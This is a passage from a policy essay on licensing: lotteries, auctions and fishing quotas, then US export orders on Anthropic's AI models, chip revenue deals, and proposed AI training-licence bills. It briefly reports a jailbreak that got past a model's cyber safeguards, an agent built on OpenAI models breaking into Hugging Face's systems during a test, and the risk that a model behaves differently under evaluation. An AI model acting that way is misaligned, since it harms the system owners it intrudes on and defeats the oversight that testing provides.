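The United States used lotteries for many mobile-phone licences in the 1980s, and speculators sent the regulator hundreds of thousands of applications. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. The lottery picked the winner fairly, but the public received almost none of the licence's value, and the company that wanted to run the network had to buy the licence from people who had no interest in running it. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. A ban on resale would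 have discouraged speculators, but it could also have left licences with people unable to use them.

### Shares based on past catch

New Zealand and Iceland gave each fishing company a share of the catch based on its past landings, then largely left later allocation to the market. A company can keep its share or sell it. If a company holds 1% of the quota for a stock and the total allowable catch is 50,000 tonnes, it may catch 500 tonnes that year. A fisheries minister has no yearly awards to sell, but still sets the total and can favour the whole fleet by setting it too high.

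The initial division depends on the base years, the years whose catches count. Suppose boat A landed 600, 500 and 400 tonnes in three successive years while boat B landed 200, 400 and 600. If the first two years count, A gets 65% of the shares. If the last two count, it gets 47%. An official who knows the catch records can therefore favour one boat through the choice of years. The official also has to use years that are already over, or every boat will overfish to build up a record.

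The first holders of fixed shares can receive a large windfall. If the right to catch a tonne of fish earns 1,500 a year after costs, a share of 1,000 tonnes earns 1.5 million a year. A buyer who wants a 10% return would pay about 15 million for that share, which the first holder may have received for nothing.

Iceland introduced cod quotas in 1984, based on catches in the previous three years, and a 1990 law made them freely tradable. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee ruled on a complaint from two Icelandic fishermen convicted of fishing without quota, and found that the lasting privilege of the original quota holders was discriminatory. New Zealand introduced tradable shares in 1986. The government had already removed many part-time fishers from the industry, a large number of them Māori, so they had no claim when it divided the catch. As part of a 1992 settlement with Māori, the government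 paid NZ$150 million towards the purchase of half of Sealord, a major fishing company.

Defenders answer that the first holders had already invested in boats and would have fought any reform that took away their living. They also argue that owners of lasting shares have a reason to protect the stock, because the value of their shares depends on future catches. These are good reasons to give existing fishers something, but not necessarily the full value forever. A government could give them shares that expire gradually and auction the expired part, or charge an annual fee, as Iceland does.

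The windfall from free shares is harder to correct once the shares have been sold. If a company bought its share for 15 million last year, cancelling that share would punish the company while the original holder kept the money. A government that wants part of the rent should therefore claim it when it first allocates the shares.

### Large companies and social aims

Auctions and tradable shares tend to favour companies with money. A village cooperative may fish as well as a large company but be unable to borrow enough to outbid it, and small holders of tradable shares often sell them after a bad season. Samherji became one of Iceland's largest quota holders under a system of tradable shares. IGF and ATAF warn that mining auctions can also shut out capable junior companies.

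Governments can reduce this problem with small lots, joint bids and payments spread over the life of the licence. Iceland also limits how much of the total quota one company may hold, though this works only if officials can trace the owners. Auctions can also bring in new companies. Egypt's first licensing round increased the number of gold-mining investors from one to 11, according to IGF and ATAF. When officials choose the winners, they often favour established companies anyway, as they did in South Africa's sardine round.

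Auctions also award rights by price, without regard to jobs or food supply. In 2025 Namibia's fisheries ministry gave a 10,000-tonne pilchard quota directly to Eco Fish Farms, and defended the award as a way to protect food supplies and keep the country's last working cannery open, according to NAMPA's *Government clears air on precautionary pilchard quota*. An auction winner might have sold the fish abroad. But when the ministry gave Etosha Fishing a horse mackerel quota in June 2026, it had to deny that protests by the company's workers had influenced the decision, NAMPA's *Etosha Fishing allocated horse mackerel quota* reports. Both awards may have been sensible, but it is hard for outsiders to tell without a competition.

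Defenders of auctions would sell the quota and spend the money on the social aim, which would let parliament see the cost. This works well for clinics or food aid, but less well for a cannery that needs fish and cannot easily buy it elsewhere. In that case, the ministry could still auction the quota among companies that promise to land the fish at a Namibian cannery, and then check that they do.

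Awarding quota for social reasons does not guarantee that the intended people will fish it. New Era's *Fishing consortium's quota offer unsettles industry* describes four Namibian companies that offered 12,357 tonnes of their allocated horse mackerel to the highest bidder, for up to N$43 million. The competition commission began investigating whether the offer was legal. If companies are going to auction their quota, the state could auction it instead and keep the money. India's Supreme Court took a reasonable middle position in its 2012 opinion, which allowed methods other than auctions for a social purpose if they were fair.

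### Scarcity and safety

An auction is a good way to ration something scarce when any qualified holder will do. If ten companies can all catch horse mackerel legally, the public loses little when the quota goes to the highest bidder, and it receives the winning bid. A lottery also works here, although the state gives up most of the money.

For a safety licence, the regulator must instead decide whether anyone should carry out the activity in the proposed way at all, and bids don't show that. The highest bidder may even be the most dangerous applicant. Suppose two companies want a mine that would bring either of them 100 million in revenue. One would spend 60 million on running it properly, so it can bid up to 40 million. The other would save 10 million by leaving out ventilation, so it can bid up to 50 million. Unless someone checks the ventilation first, the second company can win the auction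 because its mine is less safe.

For some activities, a government must decide both who is safe enough to qualify and who gets a limited number of licences. It can first test every applicant for safety and then, if more pass than there are licences, hold an auction among those that passed. Namibia's 2023 terms also separated these decisions. Price decided who won the monkfish quota, but the winner still had to use a licensed vessel and obey the fisheries law.

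The government has no reason to auction licences if it doesn't need to limit their number. A medicines regulator can approve every drug that is safe and effective, and it should refuse all of them if none is. Licences for AI training runs above a compute threshold would work the same way unless the government also limited the number of runs. An official would still have to judge each application, and a company could try to bribe that official to approve a dangerous one.

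## How has the United States used licensing powers over AI models and chips?

No US law requires a licence to train a large AI model, though members of Congress have proposed requiring one. The closest existing example is export licensing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export rule to stop foreign nationals from using two AI models, and since 2025 the government has sought a share of chipmakers' revenue from licensed sales to China.

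The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items, and companies apply for a licence to export them. BIS can also privately notify a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce fairly regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with public restrictions. BIS can send a letter much faster than it can issue a rule, which matters if a dangerous shipment is about to leave. But other companies can't see the letter's terms or tell whether they would get the same treatment.

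### The order of 12 June 2026

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, found a jailbreak that got around some of Fable's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico and Reuters, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House two days after the release. Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily.

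When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick explained how to apply, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and said the requirement would last "until further notice".

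Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, to whom the order did not apply.

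### Two accounts of the reasons

Much of the public account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. The Commerce Department declined to comment on the letter when Bloomberg obtained a copy. The government's side comes mainly from a presidential adviser's posts, unnamed officials, and an official's July testimony to Congress.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that recalling a widely used product over this was disproportionate, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release.

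In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. It added that several older and weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker little new capability. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and an official could reasonably worry that someone else would push the technique further.

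David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed instead that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. NDTV reports that a senior White House official called the export controls a "last resort" after hours of "begging". Semafor's unnamed source also said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had never raised this in their conversations and that it blocks access from China, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.

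News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* recounts a Reuters report that he had cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both can be right, because he could have stated the legal ground without giving the facts behind it. A company can't rebut a reason given without supporting facts, just as Namibia's rejected applicants couldn't rebut "socio-economic concerns".

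At a House hearing, a member asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, about Jassy's reported contact with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said of the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he said was the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

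Officials and Amodei evidently discussed the jailbreak before the letter went out. They disagree about what the officials told him and whether he had a fair chance to fix the problem. A dated notice describing the problem and setting a deadline to fix it would have settled both points. If the danger was urgent, the deadline could have been the next morning.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

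Both were novel uses of the law. When someone abroad uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only the answer is sent abroad. In three advisory opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, and industry had relied on them. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. The second ground concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

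Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can get much of the technology without receiving the file, through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak under the existing rules. Those rules let companies show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't by itself make every conversation with it an export.

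The order's legal basis was also a poor match for the stated danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one can, but export law let Commerce restrict access only for foreigners. The order protected against American misuse only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June for the missing information. They wanted the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

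Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week after that, which probably left the judge with little to decide. US courts will sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended, if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a trial. But if officials can use a licensing power for 18 days and then withdraw the order, courts may not rule on that power for a long time.

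### The trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the organisations on a list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar 2026) puts the list at more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable, the safer version, remained unavailable. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because officials can vet a hundred organisations but not millions of members of the public.

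A bank on the list could use Mythos to find flaws in its own software, which gave it an advantage over banks that were not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Companies on it therefore had reason to stay on good terms with him. Commerce does not appear to have published any criteria for choosing the organisations, which would leave excluded companies with no published standard to cite if they objected. Nobody has shown that Lutnick sold or traded a place.

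Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security problems, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about any malicious use it found. Anthropic had also trained a new safety filter, which it says blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

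Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued existing work. They include early government access to its most capable models, dedicated staff, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These benefits go to public bodies and may well improve safety. But Anthropic made the commitments while its two newest products depended on one official's permission and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials have more leverage over a product already on sale than over one awaiting its first licence, as Frank Roncarelli found with his restaurant. Without published conditions, the next company can't know what it would have to offer or whether it would get the same terms.

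### GPT-5.6 and a request instead of an order

In the same month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It released them first to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks, according to Mayer Brown, which quotes the statement without naming OpenAI.

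OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to CNA. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the distinction is useful. Officials who test a model judge whether it is dangerous, but if they help choose its first users, they also decide which firms get a head start on their competitors.

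The request came under an executive order of 2 June, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. Kessler made it clear at the July hearing that refusing could have consequences, saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but Anthropic's loss of two products in one evening had given developers a good reason to cooperate.

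Ordinary export licensing has more safeguards than there were in either episode. Commerce Department regulations let an applicant see why the department intends to refuse a license and respond before the decision is final.

| | Ordinary export licence | Letter of 12 June | GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, by item and destination | None for lifting the order or choosing partners | None known |
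| Reasons | Given to the applicant | A legal ground without the facts | The companies' accounts only |
| Time limit | 90 days, with some pauses | None | None |
| Appeal | To the head of BIS | A lawsuit on narrow grounds | No decision to appeal |
| Review outside Commerce | State, Defense and Energy | None required | None known |

The ordinary process has weaknesses too. The three other departments belong to the same administration, so their review is less independent than an audit by a body like India's CAG. The head of BIS hears appeals against his own bureau's refusals, and he would have struggled to overrule a letter signed by Lutnick, his superior. The Act exempts most export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but generally not that they weighed the evidence badly.

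### The Pentagon's designation and the courts

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. This was a purchasing ban rather than a licence decision, but unlike the June order, it led to court rulings.

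In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that officials had denied the company a hearing before acting, and that the designation under one defence statute was arbitrary. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Much of the evidence of motive came from officials' public statements and actions, as it had from those of Quebec's premier in *Roncarelli*. Hegseth called the company a threat days after proposing to use a law that would have treated it as essential to national security.

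On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different statute, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute defines supply chain risk more broadly and, in the majority's view, does not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert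 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and for now its products remain a legal risk for defence contractors.

Officials skipped mandatory procedures in both cases. Lin held that this had harmed Anthropic, while the appeals court called it harmless error. An agency that expects courts to treat such violations as harmless has little reason to give a company notice and a chance to reply, even where a statute requires both.

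Some observers wondered whether the June export order continued this dispute. Sacks denied it, and no known ruling or inquiry has found that it did. The speculation was predictable, given how Lutnick acted. If he had published criteria and given a factual explanation, he could have shown that he would have treated any other company the same way.

### Chip licences and a share of the revenue

Export controls on AI chips are older and more detailed. Since October 2022 Commerce has required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, which it defines by published measures of speed. The chipmaker Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and in July Nvidia said it had received assurances that licences would be granted.

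In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain chips in China in exchange for export licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment.

Critics raised two legal objections. The US constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. The companies could not sell without the licence, which makes it hard for supporters to argue that the payments were voluntary and so neither a tax nor a fee. The government also could not easily call the payments a charge for services, because they were set as a percentage of revenue. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down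 a harbour charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the cost of the services provided.

A court may never hear these arguments. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to sue, but keeping 85% of the revenue was better for them than getting none, and a lawsuit might have lost them the licences. Bribery persists for a similar reason, since neither side wants to report it. The important difference is that this money was meant for the treasury, so the arrangement was closer to an auction with one bidder and no published reserve price.

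The administration defended the sales as well as the payment. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and officials argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they were right, the sales did little harm and the public might as well receive part of the profit, but it is unclear why the chip needed a licence. If the chip did threaten national security, taking 15% of the price would not reduce the threat. Officials who judge whether an export is dangerous should not also have a revenue target. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the deal would give the government an incentive to grant licences.

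In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. The following month the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips as they entered the United States on their way to China. It probably taxed the import instead of the export to avoid the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

In January 2026, Commerce also published criteria for chips below stated limits on speed and memory, replacing a general presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters must show, among other things, that their sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, and that they send China no more than half the volume they sell at home. Outsiders could check a rule like the volume limit if the awards were public. But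 the Act generally keeps licence applications confidential, so competitors can't compare the winners with the criteria, which South Africa's fishing companies were able to do.

### What Congress would see

A law signed in August 2025 requires the Commerce Department to send congressional committees a yearly report on licence applications for exports to blacklisted companies in China and certain other countries. The requirement does not cover sales to Chinese firms that are not blacklisted, and those firms include many of the likely buyers of AI chips.

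The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would go much further. BIS would have to give two congressional committees a copy of the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company based in China, Russia or another country of concern. The period would be 60 days for applications it sends in the summer, when members are often away. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 30 April, and it went to the Senate's banking committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill in January.

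The file would name the final user and state the quantity and all the conditions. BIS would also have to certify several things and supply the analysis behind them, including:

- that the licence has enforceable means of keeping the chips from supporting a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
- that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers;
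- that it will not harm the American lead in total computing power, or national security generally.

The director of national intelligence could add a different technical assessment, so Congress might learn when an official had approved a sale against expert advice. BIS could not avoid this by issuing a general licence for many sales. The bill would also cancel existing licences and ban new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI competition. Its definition covers chips with fast memory as well as those with fast processors, so it would include the H20.

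These rules would make a revenue deal harder to hide, because the committees would see all the licence conditions before the sale. Members could question the end user or the security analysis in time to stop the shipment. India's auditor, by contrast, reported on the spectrum licences more than two years after the government had issued them. But the committee members are politicians, and one with a chip company in his district might press for approval as readily as another might press for refusal.

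BIS has to give the committees advance notice only when it intends to approve a licence. If an official left one company's application unanswered while its competitor's was approved, the official would not have to tell the committees about the delay. The notice requirement also covers chip sales, not access to models, so it would not apply to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

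## Would criteria and audits work for licences to train large AI models?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would subject chip exports to closer scrutiny but would not affect model training. A training licence would be harder to judge than an export licence, because an official would have to decide before the model exists. Most proposals before Congress avoid this problem by applying after the model exists.

### What the proposals would do

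*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed licensing scheme, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A company planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization from a regulator. The authorization would record the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how the model's capabilities will grow, and safety and security measures that the regulator has verified. During training, the regulator would specify requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that it meets each one. The results would determine whether it could release the model, and on what conditions.

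*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and a process for reviewing models. If the agency then approved models one at a time, it would in effect be licensing their training. The bill would also permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", which includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

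The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require a licence to train. Large developers would have to register, name their main owners and pay a fee, and no official could refuse a company that did so. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

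Anthropic has written a bill of its own, according to an October 2026 Reuters article relaying a report by Politico. It has similar limits for deaths and damage but a shorter list of causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making suspension difficult, because it would be subject to the law and had lost the use of two products to a Commerce order four months earlier. The bill would still separate duties, because a judge would decide the case rather than the official who wants the model stopped.

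| | *Certified Safe* | Sanders and Casar's bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A regulator | A new federal agency | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Stage | Before training and before release | Development and release | Any stage, once danger is imminent | Release or use |
| Criteria | Verified safety measures, then requirements for each model | A ban on superintelligence, with other rules to follow | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk from three causes |
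| Appeal | None in its summary | None in the sponsors' summary | A hearing inside Commerce, then a federal court | The case starts in court |
| Who audits | The regulator checks experiments | The agency monitors models | Auditors the developer hires | Registered evaluators the developer may pay |

None of these is law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that one sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. His Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws. The new text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One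 AI Rulebook* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's bill is reportedly H.R. 10538 in the House. They announced it as "forthcoming legislation" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

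Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form AI legislation will take. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) adds that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

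Some other proposals deal mainly with the release of models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that senators are negotiating, which would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in court. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before deployment. It lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the bill was introduced.

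A law that applies only once a model is released can miss earlier dangers. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began in a test, so the bill might not have covered it.

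### What a compute threshold can settle

A compute threshold can settle who needs to apply. The FRONTIER Act and the 2024 Senate bill both use 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate its own total from the hardware:

computation = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and they average 40% of that speed. The chips do 8 × 10^18 operations per second in total, so they reach 10^26 operations in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the dates can check the calculation, so an official can't easily exempt a friend.

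The threshold can't show whether the run is safe. Similarly, a rule that boats over 12 metres need a licence identifies the boats without testing their captains. Two companies could each use 2 × 10^26 operations, one to train a model with strong safeguards and the other to train one that helps users make pathogens. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges, including that the threshold may not filter out safe models, and recommends research into better filters.

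A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. According to the same report, the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. Even at fourfold growth, the largest run would be 64 times bigger after three years, and a threshold meant for a few exceptional models would cover many ordinary ones. The threshold can also miss models it was meant to cover, because better training methods let a company reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a capability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today will take 5 × 10^25 in three years, half the threshold.

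Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. She could exempt models that had become ordinary, but only Congress could bring in smaller models that had become dangerous. This is odd, because the bill also requires her to take account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. She could also use her power to favour a company, for example by raising the threshold to just above the size of its next training run. The bill limits this by requiring public comment and a delay of at least 180 days before a change takes effect.

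The threshold's effect also depends on which computation counts towards it. The FRONTIER Act adds later fine-tuning to the original run, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and continuing under another name. The Act does not appear to count the computation used to train a larger model whose answers become training material for a smaller one. A company could therefore use 10^26 operations to train one model, then use its answers to train a smaller but capable model that falls outside the rules.

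### Judging a model before it exists

A fisheries ministry can look at a company's past landings, but a regulator licensing AI training has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If a company predicts that its next model will solve 40% of the problems in a test of hacking skill, and the finished model solves 70%, the company may have misled the regulator or been surprised itself. *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities sometimes appear in unpredictable jumps, so even an honest forecast may be badly wrong. An official could accept a weak forecast from a company he favours and reject a similar one from its rival, and it would be hard to show favouritism.

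Criteria work better when an inspector can check them before training starts. Examples include who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), whether staff can stop the run, and whether the company has tested its plan for a security breach. A company could meet all these criteria and still train a dangerous model, but an official who refused a licence to a company that met them would have to explain why.

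A regulator could also replace one large forecast with a series of measurements. The licence might cover the first quarter of the run, after which the company would test the unfinished model and automatically be allowed to continue if the results stayed below published limits. *Certified Safe* similarly recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable progress is. Testing in stages would work less well if a model could behave differently under test, or if the testers had not found the best way to draw out its abilities.

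Under the FAA approach, the regulator would write the requirements for a model's release during training, when it already knew whose model it was judging. This weakness would matter more for AI than for aircraft. Tailored requirements are sometimes necessary, because a model designed for biology poses different dangers from one designed to write software. But the regulator could publish a common list of requirements in advance and give written reasons for each addition or exemption.

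Some proposed standards are vague enough to support almost any decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 50, which raises the expected loss to $200 billion. Nobody can yet measure such chances precisely enough to distinguish these cases, so the result depends on the verifier's judgement, much as the "socio-economic concerns" criterion left the choice to Namibia's minister.

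Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence has the same problem. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes today's leading models as expertly solving complex problems on their own. An agency head could argue that such a model already matches people across a broad range of tasks, or that it doesn't because it still fails at some easy ones. Because prison sentences could reach 20 years, the final text would need a much more exact test.

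More exact tests would also become outdated sooner. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing a testing method in statute. Regulators can revise a method faster than Congress, but letting them do so gives them more discretion. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator change its tests at stated intervals, provided it published its reasons and judged runs already under way by the old tests unless a serious danger had emerged.

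### What the regulator can publish

South Africa published applicants' scores so losing companies could compare them, but an AI regulator could not safely publish everything in a developer's file. A report that a model's filter misses certain requests about pathogens would help anyone who wanted to make pathogens. Details of how a company stores its model weights could help someone steal them. If test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass the test.

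Publishing what the tests cover, the pass marks and the results, while keeping the questions secret, would protect most of this information, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the examination paper. However, officials with access to the questions could sell them. State workers in Illinois took bribes to coach truck drivers through their licensing tests, and an AI developer could pay far more. The regulator would need to record who had seen the questions, choose them from a large pool shortly before each test, and let a second body repeat some of the tests with different questions.

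The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove trade secrets, security details and similar material from the reports they publish if they describe and justify each removal. They must keep the full versions for at least five years. Federal and state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review excessive cuts to a verifier's report, but rival developers and journalists could not. The verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A court or congressional committee with access to the full files would therefore have to make the comparisons that South African fishing companies made for themselves.

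### A handful of applicants

South Africa received more than 2,000 applications for fishing rights in one round, while a regulator of large training runs might deal with fewer than ten companies. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Stan names only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models.

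With so few cases, an auditor could examine every decision instead of a sample. Officials could also more easily write a rule to benefit one company, because they would know in advance whom each threshold or exemption affected. Statistical tests that might reveal favouritism among hundreds of fishing companies, such as checking for a suspicious cluster of scores just above the pass mark, would be useless.

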